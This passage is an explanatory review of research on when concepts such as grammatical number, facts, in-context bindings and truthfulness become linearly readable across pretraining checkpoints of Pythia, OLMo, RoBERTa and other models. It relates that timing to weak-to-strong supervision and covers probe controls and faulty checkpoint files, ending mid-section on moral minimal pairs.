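# When the concepts that weak supervision elicits become linearly readable during language-model pretraining

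## Weak labels, linear probes and saved checkpoints

Weak supervision means training a model on labels that contain many errors. For language models, the labels usually come from a smaller model, called the weak supervisor, and the larger model trained on them often becomes more accurate than the labels. The common explanation is that the larger model had already acquired the relevant concept before it saw any labels, so even poor labels were enough to elicit it. If so, weak labels should fail on a model that has not yet acquired the concept, which raises the question of when in training a model acquires it.

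Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over hundreds of billions of tokens of text. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token of the input. The next layer takes these hidden states as its input. After the last layer, a matrix called the readout turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Pretraining does not label nouns as plural or sentences as false. If a model learns to make such distinctions, it does so because they help it predict tokens, and they should then leave some trace in its hidden states. Developers sometimes save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can look for a concept at many points in a single run.

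### Reading a concept with a linear probe

The usual instrument is a linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers fit to the hidden states while leaving the model unchanged. It has a weight vector w, with one entry for each number in the hidden state h, a bias b, and a threshold, normally zero. The probe computes

score = w · h + b

and predicts "yes" when the score is above the threshold. Suppose a toy model has hidden states of three numbers, and a probe for plural subjects has w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5. For the hidden state (2, −1, 0.5) the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, so the probe predicts a plural. Many studies fit w and b by logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), here about 0.65, and looks for the weights that make the correct labels most probable. The test then uses examples left out of the fitting.

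Accuracy is the share of test examples that land on the right side of the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose three plural subjects score 2.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and three singular ones score 0.4, −0.3 and −1.0. With the threshold at zero, five of the six are classified correctly, an accuracy of 0.83. The plural subject scores higher in eight of the nine plural–singular pairs, an AUROC of 0.89. Adding 2 to every score lowers accuracy to 0.50 but leaves AUROC at 0.89. The two measures are therefore not interchangeable, and the checkpoint studies use both.

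A linear probe is a lenient test because it is trained on correct labels. If it succeeds, some linear boundary in the space of hidden states separates the two classes, but the model may not use that boundary, and training on much worse labels may not find it.

### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when a large model learns from a small model's less accurate labels. They used this setup as a testable analogy for a future in which people may have to supervise models whose work they cannot fully check. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels to make the supervisor, and used its predictions on fresh examples as weak labels. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, and its accuracy is the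 strong ceiling against which the student is compared. The starting models were relatives of GPT-4 that had only been pretrained, and they spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and the reward modelling data behind ChatGPT, which are used to train a model to score a chatbot's replies.

When the student ends up more accurate than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues call the result weak-to-strong generalization. They measure its size as the performance gap recovered:

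performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor's accuracy is 70%, the student's is 82% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, a score of 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. With GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level supervisor, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Recovery on reward modelling was much poorer.

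Performance gap recovered gives a rough way to tell eliciting a concept from teaching it. A student without the concept can learn only from the labels, and the rule that fits them best is the supervisor's own, including its mistakes, so the student's value should be near 0. A student that already represents the concept can use it to fit most of the labels and to answer correctly where the supervisor errs. Burns and colleagues hope for this second case, in which the supervisor need only "elicit what the strong model already knows". If they are right, fine-tuning successive checkpoints of one model on the same weak labels should give values that stay near 0 for a while and then rise.

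A student that beats its weak supervisor may not have learned the concept beforehand. If the supervisor's errors were random, even a student with no prior training could average them out and do better. Burns and colleagues point out that errors in real weak labels depend on the example and are much harder to remove than uniform noise, but an untrained student fitted to the same labels would still be a sensible control. They describe the ceiling intuitively as everything the strong model knows, but enough correct labels can also teach a model something new, so a high ceiling at an early checkpoint does not prove that the model had already learned the concept.

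The ratio is also misleading when the ceiling is low, as it may well be early in pretraining. If an early checkpoint has a supervisor at 70%, a student at 71% and a ceiling at 72%, the performance gap recovered is 0.5. That is close to the 0.6 in the earlier example, but the gain is only one percentage point. A student at 69% would give −0.5. Plots of this ratio over checkpoints should therefore also show the three accuracies.

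Burns and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the end of pretraining, so their results don't show when during pretraining a concept becomes linearly readable. They also warn that pretraining text contains many examples of human-level performance on tasks like these, which may make the abilities unusually easy to elicit. The point at which a common concept becomes readable may not apply to one that rarely appears in text.

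### Four dates for one concept

Saying that a model "has" a concept at some checkpoint can mean at least four things, and each may become true at a different point in training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example prompt *The keys to the cabinet*. The verb that follows must agree with *keys*, not *cabinet*, so the right continuation depends on the grammatical number of the subject.

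Subject number is linearly available if a probe predicts it from the hidden states better than the controls do. It is expressed if the model's output reflects it, which here means that the readout gives *are* a higher score than *is*. He and colleagues explain how number can be available without being expressed. The probe takes its direction from the labels, whereas the model's preference between two words depends only on the difference between their rows of the readout. If the hidden states separate singular from plural along some other direction, the probe will detect number even though the output doesn't reflect it.

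A concept is steerable if adding its direction to the hidden states changes the output as intended. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tests this by adding the probe's direction, scaled to unit length and multiplied by a chosen strength, to the hidden state at one layer. The shift in the answer's score counts only if it stands out from the shifts that random directions of the same length produce.

Weak supervision depends on the last event, elicitation, in which fine-tuning the checkpoint on weak labels yields a student that beats its supervisor. The definitions allow elicitation to come before or after linear availability. It could come later because weak labels are full of errors and because the concept may lack salience, meaning that training more readily picks out something else that the model represents. It could also come earlier, since fine-tuning alters the hidden states and a few hundred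 examples might be enough to make a concept linearly readable when no linear probe could read it beforehand. Finding the order requires all four measurements on the same run.

### The Pythia and OLMo checkpoints

Much of this work relies on Pythia (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023), a family of models built for studying how language models develop. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size has two versions, one trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and one trained on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Within a version, models of all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, so a difference in timing between sizes should not come from the data.

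Each training step in Pythia updates the weights once, using 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. The full run of 143,000 steps uses 299.9 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each model, at step 0 (before any training), at the ten powers of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000.

| Step | Tokens seen | Share of training |
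|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.27 billion | 0.09% |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 0.70% |
| 10,000 | 21.0 billion | 7.0% |
| 64,000 | 134.2 billion | 44.8% |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% |

Eleven checkpoints cover the first 0.36% of training, up to step 512, but the next two are at steps 1,000 and 2,000. The learning rate warm-up ends between those two, at step 1,430. This spacing is too coarse for studying at least one ability, indirect object identification, which is the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The public checkpoints could not resolve an early period of below-chance performance on this task, so the Hugging Face user teys7007 retrained the 160-million-parameter model from scratch and saved it more often, in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*.

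The original suite also has only one run per size and version, so it can't show how much an onset would move under a different random initialisation. PolyPythias (van der Wal et al., 2025) fills this gap for the smaller models with 45 further runs, using nine new random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters.

Repeating an analysis on OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, can test whether a result is specific to Pythia. He et al. use OLMo-2-7B, which differs from Pythia in architecture, tokenizer, training set, optimiser and schedule. They take 32 checkpoints, from step 150 to step 928,000, from its first training stage, which is the main phase of pretraining. Step numbers are not comparable between the two families, because step 1,000 is 0.7% of the way through Pythia's training but only about 0.1% of the way through this stage of OLMo's. The 32 checkpoints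 leave out step 0, so a study using only these checkpoints would have no untrained model for comparison.

#### Files with the wrong weights

In 2026 several researchers found that some of the public Pythia files hold the wrong weights. Most of the errors are in Pythia-2.8B, which has had five successive releases on Hugging Face. Li (2026) compared them in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*. The two oldest looked sound. In the third, every checkpoint was a copy of a final checkpoint from the older releases. In the fourth, the deduplicated version was fine, but all the checkpoints of the standard version were identical to one another and almost identical to the finished deduplicated model. In the fifth, named simply pythia-2.8b, the fault depended on the file format. Two formats repeated a single set of weights at every step, as in the fourth release. In the remaining format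 the weights did change from step to step, but they were those of the deduplicated model.

Xun found the same problem independently. The study's software computed a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) for every checkpoint and stopped when different steps had the same hash. By October 2026 the pattern had changed. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) reports that steps 54,000 to 64,000 contain the weights of step 143,000, and that one outdated file appears under 77 different labels. Li had noted that EleutherAI, the group that maintains Pythia, was repairing the files, which may explain the change. Another model size, Pythia-1B, has a smaller fault. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) found that its step 116,000 is wrong and left out every measurement that involved it. He and colleagues include that step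 in their list for the same model, but this matters little for their main findings, which concern the first few percent of training.

The harm from such a fault depends on where it falls. Final weights under an early label are the worst case, because a probe would find the concept fully formed at step 0. A bad file at 80% of training barely affects an early onset. As Xun points out, a normal file size and successful loading don't show that a checkpoint contains the right weights. Comparing hashes within one series catches repeated weights, but it would miss the fault in the fifth release's format that tracks the deduplicated model, so hashes also have to be compared across versions.

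Li's original question also suggests that the deduplicated 2.8B model may have been trained on the wrong data. When Li resumed training from that model's step 0, the standard Pile reproduced its published checkpoints slightly more closely than the deduplicated Pile did. Li calls this evidence "convincing but not conclusive". If the model did see the wrong data, it is not quite comparable with its counterparts at other sizes.

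### From a curve to a date

To date a concept, researchers fit a new probe at every checkpoint and plot its test accuracy against the training step. The onset is the first checkpoint at which the curve passes a stated threshold. Because single checkpoints are noisy, a good rule also requires the curve to stay past the threshold. He et al. use such a rule to date when the rows of the readout begin to separate word categories such as animal nouns, and it would work equally well for hidden states. They count a category as decodable once accuracy stays at or above a threshold for three successive checkpoints. The threshold is either 0.55 or 0.05 above the step-0 accuracy, whichever is higher. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* also requires three successive checkpoints, but it uses a p-value from a permutation test as its threshold and studies how weights are paired inside a layer.

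Suppose a probe scores 0.52 at step 0, which sets the threshold at 0.57. It then scores 0.58 at step 128, 0.56 at step 256, 0.63 at step 512, 0.71 at step 1,000 and 0.74 at step 2,000. Step 128 passes but step 256 does not, so the onset is step 512, meaning that the lasting rise began after step 256 and no later than step 512. With a threshold of 0.70, the onset would be step 1,000, provided that step 3,000 also passes. Two studies of the same model may therefore report onsets that differ by a factor of two only because they used different thresholds.

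Even in an untrained network with random weights, different words produce different hidden states, and a linear classifier can use those differences. The rule therefore includes the step-0 baseline, the accuracy of the same probe on the untrained model, to show how much of the final accuracy does not come from pretraining. Xun's series has no such baseline because its earliest checkpoint is step 1,000, where the probes already reach an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size. The concept may have become readable at any time up to then, or it may have been readable from the prompts alone without any training.

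A related worry is that a probe may rely only on which words occur. If the word *not* appears mostly in a dataset's false statements, a probe can separate true from false fairly well without any representation of truth. To test for this, He and colleagues fit a lexical baseline, a classifier that sees only which words occur in their prompts. On their simplest agreement task, in Pythia-6.9B, the baseline stays near chance while the probe on hidden states approaches its ceiling, which suggests that the probe uses more than word occurrence.

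Training on shuffled labels tests the probe itself. The same agreement set has only 320 prompts, while a hidden state in Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear classifier can usually fit any assignment of labels to its training examples. Only its accuracy on held-out examples is informative. If a probe trained on shuffled labels also did well there, the cause would probably be leakage between the training and held-out examples. In the tests by He and colleagues, probes with shuffled labels stay below 0.56.

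The remaining control is how the examples are split into fitting and test sets. Probing datasets often come from templates, which are sentence frames with slots for nouns or names. A probe can learn the quirks of a template and pass the test because the same template appears there. Holding out whole templates prevents this. He and colleagues hold out nouns and pairs of names, so their probes have to generalise to new words, but the same templates appear in both sets. This makes the test weaker than it could be, which would matter more for abstract concepts such as truth than for grammatical number.

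In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) show how misleading probe results can be without these controls. They gave eight pretrained models text descriptions of engineering sketches that listed lines, circles and their coordinates but not the constraints between them. One probe predicted the relation between two elements, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options. Another predicted whether the whole sketch was under-constrained, well constrained or over-constrained. They scored both probes with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over the classes.

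On the whole-sketch property, the pretrained models scored 0.718 to 0.739, where uniform guessing gives about 0.333. Untrained copies of the same models scored 0.676 to 0.690, so pretraining added only 0.041 to 0.051. Comparing the pretrained models only with guessing would therefore overstate what they learned in pretraining. Most of the information was already in the input. Counting the elements in the sketch was enough to score 0.419, and a non-linear classifier given only the raw numbers scored about 0.70.

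Pretraining raised the score far more for the relation between two elements, by 0.174 to 0.220, to between 0.678 and 0.720. A non-linear classifier on the raw numbers again did about as well, at roughly 0.70, but a linear one scored only 0.372. So the input already contained the relation in a form that a linear classifier could not use, and pretraining made it linearly readable. Part of this gain depends on the order in which the elements appear, since shuffling them lowered the probes' scores by 0.107 to 0.129.

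Liang and colleagues have no checkpoints between the untrained and finished models, so they don't date the onset of either property. Applied to their figures, a fixed threshold of 0.55 would date the whole-sketch property to step 0. If the rule instead required a gain of 0.05 over the untrained model, most of the eight models would show no onset for that property.

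## Probing checkpoints for grammar, facts and context

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied when a single model acquires several kinds of knowledge. They retrained RoBERTa from scratch for a million steps on 205 gigabytes of text and saved about 62 checkpoints, most often in the first 12,800 steps. RoBERTa learns to fill in words removed from a text, using the words on both sides, whereas Pythia and OLMo predict the next token.

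Linear probes tested grammar by predicting, for example, a word's part of speech or which other word it depends on. The remaining tests trained no classifier and used the model's own predictions. Some compared the model's scores for a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Others removed a word that depended on a fact (such as the profession of the writer Humphrey Cobb), on common sense or on simple reasoning, and checked what the model put in its place.

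RoBERTa learned grammar before facts and commonsense. On the linear probes, 97% of the overall improvement came in the first 20% of training, and several of the sentence comparisons improved as fast or faster. On most of the factual and commonsense tests, RoBERTa took more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score, and on a few its score fluctuated or got worse. It barely learned the reasoning tasks. It stayed at chance when comparing the sizes of objects, and its best score on choosing between words such as *never* and *always* came before training began.

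Part of the gap between grammar and facts may come from the tests. Liu and colleagues used linear probes only for grammar. They dated facts by when RoBERTa could produce the answer, which was late, but a probe might have detected them earlier. The poor reasoning results are ambiguous in the same way, and they come from a model that is small by present standards. When they trained on text from other domains and in other amounts, the order of learning generally stayed the same, but the speed changed.

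### The first 20,000 steps

The first fifth of that run is 200,000 steps, so the model could learn different parts of grammar at quite different times within it. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at the start of training. They used MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models (also trained to fill in missing words) that start from different random seeds and train for two million steps. Performance on many tasks had nearly levelled off by step 20,000, the first public checkpoint after step 0, so they retrained this early stretch for five seeds and saved 29 checkpoints. They fitted linear probes for nine tasks, from parts of speech to question answering.

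Raw scores are hard to interpret here, because probes on the untrained models already scored above 60% for parts of speech and for coreference, the task of deciding which expressions refer to the same thing. So Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured codelength, the number of bits it takes to send someone the correct labels if that person already has the hidden states:

codelength = bits to describe the probe + bits to correct its predictions

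The second term adds up −log₂ p over the examples, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A label with p = 0.5 adds one bit, and one with p = 0.99 adds about 0.014 bits. The first term measures how far the probe's weights depart from a prior that favours zeros. A probe that memorises words one by one needs many precise weights, so it takes many bits to describe even if its accuracy is high. Dividing a checkpoint's codelength by the codelength at step 0 shows how much pretraining has helped.

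Both measures improved most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Scores for parts of speech and topic passed 90% of their final values within about 10,000 steps. Syntactic dependencies and coreference took until about step 100,000 to reach that level, and scores for named entities, sentiment and inference between sentences were still improving after that. Question answering stayed close to its baseline, perhaps because a linear probe is too simple for it. Among named entities, scores for times and numbers levelled off early, while those for people and organisations kept rising, probably because the model was still being trained on new names.

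The probes' directions kept changing after their scores levelled off. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured this by treating each probe's weights as a subspace of the hidden states and computing the angle between subspaces, where 0° means they coincide and 90° means they are orthogonal. From one checkpoint to the next, the angle was about 45° during the steep phase and 5° to 20° at the end of training. Because the gaps between checkpoints vary, these angles don't measure how fast the directions changed, but they are a good reason to fit a new probe at every checkpoint. At the same step, probes on models trained from different seeds differed by more than 80°, although their scores were similar. The most informative layers were at first in the lower half of the network for all the tasks and differed between tasks only later, so a probe at one fixed layer may show when a concept became readable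 at that layer rather than in the network as a whole.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also fine-tuned whole models on correct labels, starting from steps 0, 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and two million. From step 20,000, most tasks reached 90–95% of the performance achieved from the final checkpoint. Models fine-tuned from step 5,000 fell short of that, even though this step is in the middle of the probes' steepest rise. They estimate that pretraining becomes useful at around step 10,000, or 0.5% of the run. This is an interpolation, because no fine-tuning run started there, and the results only place the point between steps 5,000 and 20,000.

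Two tasks did not follow this pattern. Question answering became usable only when fine-tuning started after step 20,000. Part-of-speech tagging reached its final score even when fine-tuning started from random weights, so the model could learn the concept from the labels alone.

Both studies used models that fill in missing words. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied next-token models instead, in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They probed 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B for twelve properties, including word frequency, part of speech and type of named entity. As a control for each probe, they gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can score well on the control only by memorising words, so they subtracted the control's score from the real one and called the difference selectivity.

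They dated each property by the interval in which selectivity rose fastest on a logarithmic scale of steps. For parts of speech in Pythia-410M, this gives about step 490, or about step 380 when the probes are fitted on half as much data. Both are around 0.3% of the way through training, so grammar becomes readable early in this family too. The step count roughly doubles from one checkpoint to the next, so the difference between 380 and 490 means little.

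Dating a property by its steepest rise needs no threshold, but it can mislead in other ways. In Pythia-1B, word frequency became readable fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five layers and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others. The average date falls between these two periods, when few layers were changing fastest. The method also dates two syntactic properties, the length of a dependency and its depth in the sentence, even though their selectivity stayed negative throughout, meaning that their probes never beat the control.

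Wang and colleagues also tested whether next-token prediction was sensitive to these concepts while they were forming. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden states, which shows the directions in which a small change would most affect the prediction. They then measured how much of the squared gradient lay in the probe's subspace. In Pythia-410M, a 15-dimensional subspace of the 1,024-dimensional hidden states would contain about 1.5% of it by chance. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the measured share divided by the chance share, so a share of 3% scores 1. They then subtracted the control probe's score to get what they call Concept Energy.

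The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in Pythia-410M and for 9 in Pythia-1B. The step by which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated came before that rise for only 4 properties in each model. The order therefore depends heavily on which point on the Concept Energy curve is used. High Concept Energy also doesn't show that the model uses the concept.

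### Facts and how often they occur

Nouns and verbs appear in almost every sentence of the pretraining data, but a particular fact may appear only a few times. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference in frequency explains when models come to represent facts linearly. They studied relations such as country to capital and musician to instrument.

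Instead of training a classifier, they approximated the model's own computation. Take the prompt *Miles Davis plays the*. Let s be the hidden state for *Miles Davis* at a middle layer, and o the final hidden state from which the model predicts *trumpet*. Many non-linear steps lie between the two, but for some relations a single linear map does nearly the same job for every subject:

o ≈ W s + b

Merullo and colleagues estimated W by averaging the derivatives of o with respect to s over eight examples, then rescaled it for each relation. They tested the map by using it to edit the subject's hidden state so that the model would predict another musician's instrument. The map's causality score is the share of edits that succeed, and they treated a score above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear. This score measures the effect of an intervention, so it is closer to steerability than to linear availability.

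They then searched the roughly two trillion tokens of OLMo's training data for sequences containing both the subject and the object of a fact. Across relations and eight checkpoints, the average number of these co-occurrences correlated with causality at 0.82. Counts of subjects alone and objects alone correlated less strongly, at 0.66 and 0.59. Average causality passed 0.9 at about 1,000 co-occurrences per pair in OLMo-7B and about 4,000 in OLMo-1B, whether a relation reached that threshold early or late in training. For GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters trained on the Pile, the threshold was about 2,000, but this was measured only in the finished model and so doesn't show timing.

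If these thresholds hold, when a relation becomes linear depends on how often its examples appear in the training data. Suppose the pairs in one relation co-occur five times per billion tokens on average. OLMo-7B would reach 1,000 co-occurrences after 200 billion tokens, and OLMo-1B would reach 4,000 after 800 billion. For a relation ten times as common, they would reach those thresholds after 20 and 80 billion tokens. A different training mix would also change the timing for every relation. A single date for "factual knowledge", such as the one from the RoBERTa study, therefore partly reflects how common the tested facts were. Grammar may appear early for a similar reason, although Merullo and colleagues counted only facts.

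A rare relation may never become linearly readable during pretraining. Stars and the constellations that contain them co-occur about 21 times per pair in the whole dataset. At that rate, reaching 1,000 co-occurrences would take some 95 trillion tokens, nearly fifty times the length of the run. Yet with five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B names the right constellation 84% of the time, while causality is only 44%. The model evidently recalls these facts in some way that one linear map doesn't capture, so failing to find such a map doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Causality can also exceed accuracy during training. For the relation between foods and countries, it reached 65% while accuracy was still 42%.

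The evidence is correlational because nobody trained a model with only the frequencies changed, and common relations may also be simpler. Linear maps also sometimes form below the threshold. The earliest OLMo checkpoint in the study had already been trained on 41 billion tokens, about as many as Pythia processes in 19,500 steps, so the study cannot show how early the most common relations became linear.

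### Following features without labels

All of these studies began with a list of concepts to look for. A sparse crosscoder needs no such list. It is a small network that takes the hidden states of the same token at many checkpoints and compresses them into one shared list of features, almost all of which are zero for any given token. It then reconstructs every checkpoint's hidden state from that list. If h_t is the hidden state at checkpoint t, the two steps are

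f = σ(Σ_t E_t h_t + b)

ĥ_t = D_t f + c_t

where σ is a non-linear function that sets most features to zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix E_t and decoder matrix D_t, but all share the feature list f. Column i of D_t is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t. Training penalises long columns as well as reconstruction errors, so a column shrinks towards zero wherever its feature doesn't help. Plotting the column's length against the training step shows when the feature appears, and researchers name it afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most.

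*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracked features across 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, at one middle layer of each model. Some features were present at random initialisation and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted once formed. At about the same step, most features changed direction, and their new directions were almost at right angles to their old ones. A probe fitted at step 512 would therefore probably fail at step 2,000, even if the concept were readable at both steps.

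Simple features came before complex ones. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a token appears again and help predict the token that followed it before, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Features that depend on the wider context appeared in the same range. The tendency is weaker across all features. When Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features in Pythia-160M, the correlation between the ratings and the time of each feature's peak was only 0.31.

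These dates only approximate when features become readable. The crosscoder computes its feature list from all the checkpoints together, so the final model's hidden states affect whether a feature counts as active on a given text. A long column at step 1,000 shows that the early hidden states vary with that feature, but someone with only that checkpoint might not have been able to find it.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared two or three checkpoints at a time in one-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. It estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's choice of the correct verb form by approximating the effect of setting that feature to zero. It then divided the feature's effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its effects across the compared checkpoints, which gives the feature's relative importance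 over training.

Bayazit and colleagues compared Pythia checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for the word fragment *-ists* had importance shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14 at these checkpoints, so it mattered mainly early. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. In general, features for grammatical classes replaced detectors for particular word fragments, and new features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off at about 4 billion tokens. In BLOOM, many features that had served one language were later replaced by features shared across several, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer than the European languages did. A probe for grammatical number could therefore have the same accuracy at two checkpoints while relying on different features. Naming the features is partly a matter of judgement, as Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge, and their gradient method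 only approximates the effect of removing a feature.

### Associations made in the prompt

Facts and grammar hold across many texts, but other information exists only in the current prompt, so the model has to work it out each time. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied a simple case known as binding. Each prompt paired several entities with one-word tasks, added some distracting tokens, and ended with a query for one entity's task. They drew the pairs at random for every prompt, so nothing learned about an entity in pretraining could reveal the answer.

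Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the end of the question. There were 25 possible tasks, so random guessing would be right 4% of the time. But with six pairs in the prompt, a probe that detected only which words were present could guess among those six and be right one time in six, so they used this stricter baseline of 0.167. The table gives the rank correlation between probe accuracy and training step, which is 1 if accuracy rises at every checkpoint.

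| Pythia size | Checkpoints | Correlation with step | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 9 | −0.24 | near baseline |
| 410M | 10 | +0.47 (not significant) | near baseline |
| 1B | 14 | +0.89 | 0.65–0.71 |
| 1.4B | 7 | +1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| 6.9B | 7 | +0.96 | 0.65–0.71 |

The smaller OLMo model needed more examples but still acquired a linear form for the relations, whereas the two smallest models here show no onset of linearly readable binding within the full run. The probe read a fixed middle layer, so the binding could still be stored elsewhere or in a non-linear form. A second implementation, with its layer selected on separate data, also found no significant rise at 410M. At 1.4B it found a rise from 0.261 to 0.972, but its first measurement was already above the baseline, so the study dates the growth of readability better than its beginning. The paper also reports a rise at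 two of three OLMo-2 sizes, but the release omits the code for those results, so readers can't check how the probe layers were chosen.

Ravulapalli and Chadha then tried to correct the model's wrong answers by pushing the hidden state from the model's answer towards another one. When they supplied the right answer as the target in Pythia-1.4B, the push corrected 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000, 239 of 298 at step 8,000 and 241 of 271 at the end. When the probe chose the target, the push corrected 3, 56 and 174 errors at those checkpoints. By step 8,000, a push towards the right answer usually worked, but a push towards the probe's choice corrected far fewer errors. The layer varied between checkpoints, which makes the exact counts hard to compare.

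When a probe is right and the model is wrong, the model's output scores may still contain the correct answer. Suppose the answer is 0 or 1, and the model always gives option 0 a score of 0. It gives option 1 a score of −2 when the answer is 0 and −1 when the answer is 1. The model always chooses 0, but option 1's score is enough to identify the correct answer. To test whether this happens, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one classifier on Pythia-1.4B's final hidden state and another on its scores for the 25 tasks. On the last checkpoint's errors, the hidden-state classifier had no detectable advantage.

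These results all concern pairs written out in the prompt. In a separate test with finished models, the prompt described the contents of boxes and then changes to those contents. Probes recovered the initial contents with 0.54 to 0.87 accuracy, but the contents after the changes with at most 0.29 accuracy.

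## Probing checkpoints for truth, morality and harm

People who supervise AI systems want to elicit concepts such as whether a statement is true, an act is wrong or a request is harmful. It is harder to tell when these concepts become linearly readable than when grammar does, because a probe can often predict the label from the words of the text alone. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the first large study of such concepts during pretraining, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*. They fitted linear probes at 360 checkpoints of Amber, a seven-billion-parameter model from the open LLM360 project, using one dataset for each of five aspects of trustworthiness.

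| Aspect | Source of the texts | What the probe has to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | TruthfulQA | Questions followed by a correct or an incorrect answer |
| Toxicity | ToxiGen | Toxic and benign statements about minority groups |
| Privacy | ConfAIde, plus texts written by GPT-4 | Texts that do or don't violate someone's privacy |
| Fairness | StereoSet | Sentences with and without a stereotype |
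| Robustness | SST-2 film reviews | Original sentences and copies with some letters switched between upper and lower case |

For each dataset, the study probed the last token's hidden state in all 32 layers of every checkpoint, which makes 11,520 probes. Accuracy rose over the early checkpoints and then fluctuated for the rest of training. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers. OLMo-7B showed the same pattern.

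Some of the early change happened before Amber's first public checkpoint. Qian and colleagues estimated how much information each layer shares with the input, and found that it only fell across the public checkpoints. When they retrained the first stretch from random weights and saved checkpoints more often, they found a short rise before the fall. The information each layer shares with the labels generally rose throughout. They interpreted these trends as a short phase of fitting the data followed by a long phase of compression, although they estimated the information indirectly, from a measure of statistical dependence.

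The probing curves show that some information related to each label becomes readable early, but they don't identify that information. Qian and colleagues reported no lexical baseline. A probe can classify the robustness dataset just by detecting odd capital letters, and toxic statements may contain words that benign ones lack.

One result does suggest that the directions carry more than surface cues. Qian and colleagues took the checkpoint halfway through pretraining and subtracted its average hidden state for untruthful answers from its average for truthful ones. They then searched for a suitable layer and strength at which to add this difference to the hidden states of AmberChat, the finished chat model. The share of answers that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 39% to 73%. A direction computed from AmberChat itself raised it to 70%, so the halfway checkpoint's direction still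 worked in the finished model. The change also had drawbacks, including that accuracy on the altered film reviews fell from 58% to 52%.

### Moral words and moral meaning

To separate vocabulary from meaning, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, fitted four kinds of probe to the same training run. The model was OLMo-2 1B, with 37 checkpoints taken every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. By the last checkpoint, the model had processed about 76 billion tokens, roughly 3.5% of its full training. Each dataset consists of minimal pairs, in which two sentences have opposite labels but differ only in a word or two or in word order. The input to each probe is the average of the hidden states over all the tokens in a sentence.

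The simplest moral pairs swap one morally loaded word for a neutral one, as in *She betrayed the woman* and *She greeted the woman*. The probe has to pick out the first sentence. If *betrayed* has appeared with the same label in another pair, a classifier given only that word will get this pair right.

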